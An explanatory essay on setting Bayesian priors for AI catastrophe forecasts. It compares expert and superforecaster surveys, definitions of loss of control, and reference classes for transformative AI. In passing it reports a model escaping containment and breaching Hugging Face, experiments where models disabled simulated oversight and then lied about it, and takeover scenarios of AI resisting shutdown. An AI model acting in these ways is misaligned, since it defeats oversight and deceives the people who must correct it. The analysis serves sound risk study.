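# Setting priors about AI outcomes when experts disagree

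## What is being forecast and how a prior works

Forecasts about AI outcomes are probabilities that people assign to events such as human extinction, mass death or the loss of human control over AI systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine these odds. People in the field therefore share their best guesses, usually called p(doom).

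Those guesses differ widely. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 participants spend eight weeks reading about and debating AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried half finished with a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical half with 0.12%. For someone who has read both sides and has no special reason to distrust either, it would be premature to pick one or split the difference before knowing which event the two numbers describe and how a belief about such an event should respond to evidence.

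### Staying in control and turning out well

People often run together two questions: whether AI systems will stay under human control, and whether things will turn out well. Loss of control means a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that shape important outcomes. That is a claim about who can steer, and it leaves open where things end up. All four combinations are possible:

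- People keep control and the outcome is good. AI remains a tool, roughly as the internet is, and doctors, engineers and officials use it, overrule it and switch it off when they see fit.
- People keep control and the outcome is bad. A government runs perfectly obedient AI systems for surveillance and censorship, and makes itself impossible to vote out.
- People lose control and the outcome is good. AI systems with humane goals run the economy and public administration. Nobody could take the job back, and people live long, free and pleasant lives.
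- People lose control and the outcome is bad. AI systems with goals that nobody chose resist shutdown and take over the land and energy that people need to live.

Bad actors could plausibly use obedient AI to undermine democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040, which could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone.

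Whether humans could lose control to AI and still have a good future is more contested. Some participants in the 2023 study did not think it would necessarily be bad for AI to displace humans as the main force in the world. The institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, concedes that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take the possibility seriously. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it criticizes writers for often assuming that losing control of AI systems means losing this broader ability, without explaining how one leads to the other. Most people, for example, have no say in how the electricity grid runs but can still use it to light their homes.

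*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on human work, and that AI could remove this dependence. In its milder scenario, "relative disempowerment", people stay prosperous but lose their influence over the economy. In the harsher one, "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs. The paper calls even the milder scenario an enormous loss of human potential, but someone else might find it acceptable because people would still live comfortably. Two forecasters could agree about every physical fact of that future and still report very different probabilities of a bad outcome, because they disagree about values.

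Losing control of AI and getting a bad outcome are separate events with separate probabilities. The probability of a bad outcome is the probability of losing control times the chance that things then go badly, plus the probability of keeping control times the chance that things go badly anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that loss of control has a probability of 10% and turns out badly half the time, while keeping control turns out badly 5% of the time. The total is 5% + 4.5% = 9.5%, and nearly half of it comes from cases where AI does what its operators tell it to do.

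### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Extinction is the simplest outcome to define, since it means no humans are left. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, an AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, or more than 800 million people at today's population. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent collapse or disempowerment of humanity.

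Researchers define existential catastrophe differently, and the differences can change a forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues defined it as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the human population below one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100. If AI systems took over permanently, built a booming economy for their own purposes and left ten million people alive in it, that would not be an existential catastrophe under this definition, but it would be under the one Kulveit and colleagues use, which includes permanent disempowerment. Someone who thought such a takeover quite likely could therefore give a probability of 0.5% under the first definition and 20% under the second without contradiction.

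Loss of control is defined even more loosely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no agreed definition. They sorted the scenarios by severity and persistence, from easily contained deviations to human extinction. Some definitions also depend on whether people could regain control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two official wordings. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report of 2025 adds the condition that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

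An incident in July 2026 shows how much a forecast can depend on that condition. An OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios reported in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). This was arguably a brief loss of control under the European wording, so a forecaster asked whether loss of control will ever occur would have to answer that it already has. It was not one under the stricter wording, because people could still stop the system. Definitions also differ on whether the AI has to do anything hostile. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure.

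Extinction can't be more probable than AI catastrophe or existential catastrophe for the same cause and deadline, because every extinction is also a case of both. The definitions don't imply any other ranking of probabilities. If terrorists used an obedient AI system to design a virus that killed a billion people, that would be an AI catastrophe without loss of control, and humanity could recover from it. A peaceful and permanent AI takeover would be loss of control, and on some definitions an existential catastrophe, even if it caused no deaths.

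So a forecast of one outcome cannot stand in for a forecast of another, even when the numbers look alike. Axios also reports a one-in-five chance from a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. That looks like the 20% of the worried group in 2023, but it refers to AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities, or causing mass harm that could kill millions, within five years. The size of a disagreement depends on the question too. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that experts in a 2022 tournament put human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%. When the question was the death of at least 10% of humanity within a short period, the figures were 20% and 9%. A sixfold gap became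 a roughly twofold one. (A superforecaster is a generalist with a top record in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions.)

### Credences, odds and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Forecasters can assign one to an event that will happen once or never, because a credence of 0.2 in an AI catastrophe this century describes how strongly they expect it, not how often it occurs. A prior is the credence someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The credence they reach after considering that evidence becomes their prior for the next piece. A forecaster whose credence of 0.2 already reflects last year's experiments should not raise it again because of them.

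Evidence is easier to handle in odds than in probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence, then takes one multiplication:

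posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the credence after the evidence. Written out for a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

where P(E | H) stands for the probability of E if H is true.

A prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. If the evidence is five times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, multiplying the odds by 5 gives 5 to 99, which is a probability of 5 / (5 + 99), or about 4.8%.

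Counting cases shows why this works. Suppose the hypothesis is true in 100 of 10,000 possible worlds, and the evidence appears in half of those 100 and in a tenth of the other 9,900. The evidence then appears in 50 worlds where the hypothesis is true and 990 where it is false, so the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is 50 out of 1,040, or 4.8%. The evidence favours the hypothesis five to one, because a half is five times a tenth, but the hypothesis is still probably false because its prior probability was only 1%.

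The same evidence leaves people in very different places, depending on where they began:

| Prior | Prior odds | Credence after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1 to 832 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 4.8% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 56% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 83% |

A sceptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208 to move from 0.12% to 20%. Three separate findings with a likelihood ratio of 5 each would not be enough (5 × 5 × 5 = 125), but four would be (625). The ratios can be multiplied this way only when each finding adds something that the earlier ones did not already make likely, so four reports of one experiment count as one finding.

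Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. The fact that an event has never happened may justify a low prior, but it cannot justify a prior of zero.

### Where a prior comes from

Forecasters usually get a first number by looking at similar cases. A reference class is a set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to the current one to estimate its probability from. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If 3 of 60 comparable dams failed in their first decade, the base rate for a new dam is 5%. Forecasting from this record is called taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means reasoning from a model of how the particular case works, which for a dam might include the rock under it, the concrete and the engineer's habits.

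The outside view is fairly reliable for a dam, but people disagree about which cases are similar to transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. The sceptics in the 2023 study tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when more intelligent humans arrived. Both are outside views, but they lead to very different estimates.

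### Why the prior carries so much weight

A bad prior usually does little lasting harm, because evidence soon outweighs it. Suppose one engineer thinks a new machine fails in 0.12% of runs and another thinks it fails in 20%. Twenty runs without a failure are about 85 times as likely if the low figure is right, and a hundred runs would settle the disagreement.

Forecasts of an existential catastrophe this century can't be checked against repeated trials, because the century and any such catastrophe can happen only once. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence, because both groups expected these early years to pass without one. A 20% risk spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100 is a little under 0.3% a year, so three years without a catastrophe are only about 1% more likely on the sceptics'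 figure than on the worried group's.

That leaves indirect evidence, and people can reasonably disagree about its likelihood ratio. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models, after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then produced false statements about what they had done. A worried reader might think this result is three times as likely in a world heading for loss of control as in one that is not. A sceptic might say 1.2 times, because researchers who push a model that hard will get results like this in either world. Under Bayes' rule, these ratios raise a prior of 0.12% to between 0.14% and 0.36%, and a prior of 20% to between 23% and 43%. The two ranges are still far apart because nearly all of the difference between them comes from the priors.

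The report concluded that there was too little evidence to determine whether current capabilities and propensities would grow into a risk of losing control. It came out in February 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, which is harder to attribute to an artificial test scenario. But we would also expect a breach that people notice and stop in a world where people keep control by learning from their mistakes, so the breach's likelihood ratio is open to the same kind of dispute.

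The choice of prior needs as much scrutiny as the evidence, though none of this makes a prior arbitrary. Karger's warning that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" applies to the sceptics' low probabilities as well as to the high ones. Someone who wants a defensible belief has to form a prior from past cases and from arguments about how AI works, then work out how far other people's conflicting forecasts should move it. They then have to update it as evidence arrives and decide how to act on what will probably still be a wide range of probabilities.

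## How far apart the forecasts are and why

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI catastrophe a 2.13% chance by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 12%. The medians for extinction caused by AI, which the organisers defined as a world population below 5,000, were 0.38% and 3%. The expert figures come from only about 30 people, because most of the 89 experts worked on other risks.

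Participants put more work into these forecasts than people usually put into a survey. They explained their reasoning, discussed it in teams and could win prizes for good explanations. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. But the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results are more useful as a baseline than as a guide to what people think now.

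The Forecasting Research Institute surveys current views through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, described two possible versions of 2030. In one, progress has been slow and AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, progress has been rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress.

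AI Impacts, a research group, surveys a much larger number of people who have published at leading AI venues. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The group invited nearly 20,000 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% a year earlier, and 241 language models given the same question also gave 10%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The commentator Richard Hanania points out that the researchers' lower quartile was 1% and their upper quartile 25%, so the middle half of the answers spans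 a 25-fold range.

The one-in-five chance that Axios publicised comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk, over three rounds in which they could read one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers (a Delphi study). The experts rated AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception, weapons development or cyberattacks, among the most severe risks. On average, they gave it a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democratic norms.

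| Who answered | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, tournament | 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% (median) |
| AI experts, tournament | 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% (median) |
| Superforecasters, tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 10% (median) |
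| Experts, Delphi study | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar harm, by late 2030 | 21.5% (mean, for dangerous capabilities) |
| Expert panel, if progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 10% (median) |

The 20% and 0.12% forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study are harder to reconcile, because the two groups were answering the same question with the same deadline, and their forecasts differed by a factor of about 167 after eight weeks of debate.

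### Definition and deadline

Some of the spread in the table exists because the groups were forecasting different things. The median panelist put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The Delphi experts' forecast for roughly the same years was 21.5%, which is between 20 and 270 times as high. But the panel's threshold was more than 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's was one million deaths or a large enough financial loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. If many of them had a $100 billion cyberattack in mind, they may not disagree with the panel.

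The panel's own answers change just as much with the threshold. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, compared with 1% to 5% for an AI catastrophe by the same date. The median superforecaster gave the smaller event a 70% chance. Superforecasters expect serious accidents and attacks, so they don't seem to dismiss AI risk in general. In the 2022 tournament, they disagreed with the experts about whether anything would kill hundreds of millions of people.

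The tournament figures also suggest that the groups disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether it would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough probability that a catastrophe would end in extinction. This is 18% for the superforecasters (0.38 / 2.13) and 25% for the AI experts (3 / 12). Medians from separate questions don't divide exactly, but these two results are much closer than the catastrophe forecasts of 2.13% and 12%.

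Deadlines matter in a less obvious way. A later deadline raises everyone's probability, since there is more time for things to go wrong, but in the tournament it raised the superforecasters' much faster:

| Tournament medians | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 35 | 7 | 6 |
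| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

Using forecasts from the same people in the same month, a journalist could truthfully report that experts thought extinction was either 200 times or eight times as likely as superforecasters did. Part of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is disagreement about when it could become dangerous.

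The main AI Impacts question has no deadline. Someone who thinks AI will probably be safe this century but might go badly in the next could answer 10% to that question and 1% in a survey about 2100. This makes it hard to tell whether the AI researchers were more worried than the tournament's superforecasters, or by how much.

### Speed of progress and danger at a given speed

Two people who share a definition and a deadline can still disagree about how fast AI will improve and how dangerous a given rate of progress would be. The panel's conditional forecasts help separate these two disagreements. If one person were certain of slow progress and another of rapid progress, and both otherwise accepted the median expert's view of the danger, they would put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% and 10% respectively. Forecasters on both sides explained the difference by saying that faster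 progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt.

In 2022, superforecasters and experts differed by about a factor of five on the probability of catastrophe. Different expectations about speed could in principle produce a gap of about that size, and so account for nearly all of the disagreement. They can't account for a gap like the one between 20% and 0.12%, which is a factor of 167, because removing a factor of five would still leave a factor of 33.

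The panel's white paper doesn't give the chance of each scenario, so it can't be used to weight the panel's two numbers and combine them into one. The survey question was about what the panelists themselves would say in 2030, and the average expert expected 23% of them to choose "rapid" progress and 28% to choose "slow". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded the white paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out the mistake.

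One expert might be sure that 23 out of 100 panelists will choose "rapid" in 2030, because a minority always sees things that way. Another might think there is a 23% chance that AI will advance so quickly that all 100 will choose it, and a 77% chance that none will. Both would enter 23%, but only the second believes there is a real chance of the future in which the risk of catastrophe is 10%, so multiplying 23% by 10% would be a mistake for the first. The panel's answers support a range of about 2% to 10%, assuming that moderate progress falls in between, but they don't show which number in that range to use. The experts have also changed their minds since, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier.

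The tournament's follow-up survey shows more directly how much disagreement remains when timing is set aside. The organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered had previously put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and now put extinction at 1%. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The gap narrowed from ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do once it existed.

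When the organisers moved the deadline to 2200 and kept the assumption of AGI by 2070, the superforecasters tripled their forecast to 3% and the experts raised theirs slightly to 7%, just over twice as high. Many superforecasters may have expected a long delay between the arrival of AGI and any disaster, perhaps because people would take decades to give AI enough power to do that much damage.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratios. Only 23 AI experts answered the follow-up questions, and the organisers asked about "human extinction" without the earlier definition. When the assumption was instead a year in which world output beat its previous record by more than 15%, the experts' forecast for 2100 was 3% rather than 6%, while the superforecasters stayed at 1%. But the broad pattern fits the arguments teams wrote down during the tournament. Even people who agreed on the date of AGI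 could disagree about how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. Some participants thought it would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and humans would fight back. Others answered that AI systems could improve themselves, could find methods nobody had considered, and would need to succeed only once.

### Wording and the choice of people

Small changes in wording can change answers even when the event stays nearly the same. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the phrasing. That effect is modest, but researchers' forecasts of timing moved far more. In the December 2024 survey, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but an even chance of automating every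 occupation only by 2098. The two events sound almost identical, and the 56-year difference is still unexplained. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% under one phrasing and about 1 in 15 million under another. Most people have no practice in telling one chance in a thousand from one in a million, so the format of the question probably influences their answers. Experts may respond differently from the public, but the sceptics' forecasts are similarly small, so question format may have affected them too.

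Forecasts also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers when organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. People who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried already. But self-selection explains only part of the difference, because the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank box.

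Experts also select themselves. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. This may help explain why the 2026 panel seems less worried. Its median expert put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% even assuming rapid progress, below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption, although AI had advanced a great deal in between. Profession seems to matter less, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

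It isn't clear which way the AI Impacts survey is biased. Only about 10% of the invited researchers responded, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. But people who choose a career in AI may be unusually hopeful about it, and Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

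### Forecasts that assume a government response

Forecasts of what AI will do depend partly on what forecasters expect governments to do about it. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with that estimate but expected governments to step in could give a far lower overall number.

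As with keeping or losing control, a forecast weights the risk under each government response by the probability of that response. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 10% if governments do nothing and 2% if they respond well. One thinks a good response is 90% likely and arrives at 2.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%). The other thinks it is 10% likely and arrives at 9.2%. Their forecasts differ by more than a factor of three, although they disagree only about how governments will respond.

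Forecasters seem to build such expectations into their answers. Some members of the 2026 panel thought smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before any event could kill 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because both models were already out, but it suggests that government action is a realistic possibility.

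Unusually, the Delphi study makes the assumption explicit. Its experts considered two scenarios, one with no additional measures and one in which organisations and governments make what *Prioritizing risks from AI* calls "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts". In the second scenario, the number of risks to which experts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five, although all 24 stayed above 5%.

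It is risky to use a low forecast as an argument against regulation. A reader's comment on Hanania's essay points out that some forecasters may be optimistic because they expect governments to ban or curb AI. If a government read their forecasts and decided not to act, it would remove the reason for their optimism.

### What the disagreement rests on

Experts are often unsure themselves, as well as being at odds with one another. Murphy and colleagues compared the two on questions about quantities, such as the share of work hours in which people will use generative AI by 2030. Panelists gave a range as well as a best guess, and the researchers combined these into one wide distribution. They attributed 49% of the variation to the forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to differences between forecasters. The standard way to split a combined distribution like this is

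total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their means

If one expert expects 20% of work hours and another expects 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the variance within each forecast and the variance between their means both equal 100. Anyone who consulted just one of these experts would see only half of the total variance.

That even split doesn't hold for catastrophe forecasts. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), and for the pair of 20% and 0.12%, disagreement accounts for only about 11% of the total variance. The share is small because variance measures absolute differences, and on either forecast the catastrophe probably won't happen. For someone deciding how much to spend on preventing it, the 167-fold ratio between the forecasts matters much more.

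Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the premises on which AI optimists and pessimists disagree. They collected statements about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026, and used language models to break each argument into a conclusion and its supporting premises. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. For existential risk, the researchers then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, each pair from different speakers, and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They call a contradiction a "root" if it wouldn't disappear once the speakers settled a different one.

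| Type of premise (existential risk) | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers talked most about current facts but disagreed about them relatively little. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causes and forecasts. Speakers disagreed less about values than one might expect, given the dispute over whether a comfortable future without human control would be a bad outcome. This may be because most of these speakers were arguing about extinction, which nearly everyone opposes.

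These percentages warrant caution. The speakers are guests chosen by one podcast host, and most of them never debated each other. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the collection rest on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to infer, and speakers leave values unstated more often than anything else. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers. Koçak and colleagues point out that the 2023 study, in which opponents talked for weeks, also traced the dispute mainly to causes and forecasts. But a count of contradictions can't show how much settling any one of them would change someone's probability.

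Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argued that AI will develop gradually and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a system that keeps modifying itself, and that there is no second chance after extinction. They agreed about the current state of the technology, and both regarded extinction as unacceptable. Much of their dispute was about whether a long record of recovering from mistakes is any guide to a mistake nobody could recover from.

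## Choosing a reference class for transformative AI

LeCun puts AI in the reference class of past technologies when he argues that people have always found countermeasures to new ones. Others compare AI's arrival to that of humans, after which mammoths and giant sloths died out. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, while about half of all large animal species disappeared, so the two classes have very different base rates. Transformative AI could belong to both, because it would be a new technology and might also be the first thing on Earth more capable than people. A forecaster can therefore study both records closely and still not know which one to use.

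### One event, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it affects ordinary forecasts too. Suppose a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs every day wants to know her chance of reaching 80. Say that 70% of women her age reach 80, along with 50% of the smokers among them and 85% of the daily runners. She belongs to all three groups and can't tell from the survival data which figure to use. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Women her age who both smoke and run are a narrower class, but there may be too few of them for reliable statistics. If she also narrows the class by diet, job and family history, she will eventually be its only member.

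Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem arises under every informative account of probability, including those that treat probability as a credence rather than a frequency. If the woman wants her credence to be a useful guide when she buys a pension, she has to base it on something, and then she has to decide whose survival record counts. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that calling probabilities credences doesn't settle the hard question of which objective considerations should constrain them.

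Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. There is one probability that a woman reaches 80 given that she smokes and another given that she runs, and neither is the "real" one. He conceded that this doesn't settle which of them to act on.

The difficulty is easier to reduce across many similar predictions than for a single one, such as a prediction about the arrival of transformative AI. A life insurer can check how many of its smokers reached 80, do the same for its runners, and adjust its formula until the predictions are right for both groups. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for an individual case.

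### Why start from base rates at all

Psychologists have good evidence that people forecast badly when they ignore past cases and reason about a problem directly, which is a risk in forecasting AI. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

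Their best-known example comes from 1976, when Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a school curriculum about judgment and decision making. As he recalls in McKinsey Quarterly, he asked everyone to write down how long the team would need to finish a draft of the textbook, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had given up, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had already known this, yet his own estimate was no more pessimistic than his colleagues'. The team finished eight years later.

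In his forecasting tournaments, Philip Tetlock found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it for the specific case. Base rates are especially helpful when a probability may be tiny, because people judge tiny probabilities poorly by feel. The record of past asteroid strikes, for example, lets them estimate the chance of another to at least the right order of magnitude.

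However, this evidence comes mostly from questions with close reference classes. Kahneman's expert had seen many teams do nearly the same job under nearly the same conditions. His story shows that people neglect good base rates, but we can't infer from it how much to trust poor ones.

### Six classes for superhuman AI

The fullest attempt to find base rates for AI risk is by Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He looked for sets of events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, and used each one to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, or both. These are his average figures for the first fifty years:

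| Class | What he counted | Extinction | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Species that died out, and land and living matter taken over, after humans or invasive mammals arrived | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risk from asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks, nuclear war and others | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and companies | Their share of spending, jobs, assets and citizens | – | 20% |
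| Past inventions | Threatening or major inventions, and what came of them | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Current AI systems | Deaths in reported AI incidents, and the share of work that AI could automate | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | – |
| All classes, weighted | | 3.75% | 15.7% |

Humanity has never gone extinct, so the figures for known threats come from physics or from extending a curve beyond the data, with very little simple counting. For biological terrorism, Freitas-Groff used a study that assumed a power law, under which attacks become rarer at a steady rate as the death toll grows. Extending that curve to 8 billion deaths gives a risk of about 1 in 90,000 a year. For asteroids, he used published estimates of the chance that an object more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth.

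The class of current AI systems is less reliable. Freitas-Groff took deaths from a public database of AI incidents, fitted several standard curves to them and used each one to estimate the probability of an incident that kills 8 billion people. Most of the estimates were zero, and none of the curves passed a test of fit. He also had to decide what counts as one AI system. If every AI company founded since 1982 counts as one, 0.03% of them have had a "critical" incident, meaning one that killed or nearly killed many people or seriously disrupted a country. If only major companies count, the figure is 11%.

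Rates for product defects vary even more widely, because it's unclear how bad a defect must be to resemble an AI catastrophe. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of American car models within fifty years of production. At the other extreme, Freitas-Groff puts the chance of death from a defect in meat at about 1 in 5 billion, by multiplying the share of all meat that is recalled by an assumed one-in-a-million risk of death from recalled meat. He includes both figures, though he doesn't find the class very informative.

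Humans took tens of thousands of years to kill off the large animals, so he also needed a way to turn a species' record into a fifty-year forecast. He gives weight to two assumptions. The first is that AI would change the world no faster than a biological species does, so it would do almost no damage in fifty years. The second is that the pace depends on how much computation AI systems perform. In that case, AI systems would within fifty years do as much thinking as humans did over those millennia, and as much damage. He halves the share held by governments and companies, from 40% to 20%, for similar reasons.

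To combine the classes, he starts with equal weights and reduces the weight of estimates that largely duplicate one another. He then adjusts the weights by judgement, giving the most to newly capable species, less to known threats and far less to the rest. He concludes that the probability of extinction from AI by 2070 is anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. His overall arithmetic average is about 4%, and his geometric average is about 0.03%.

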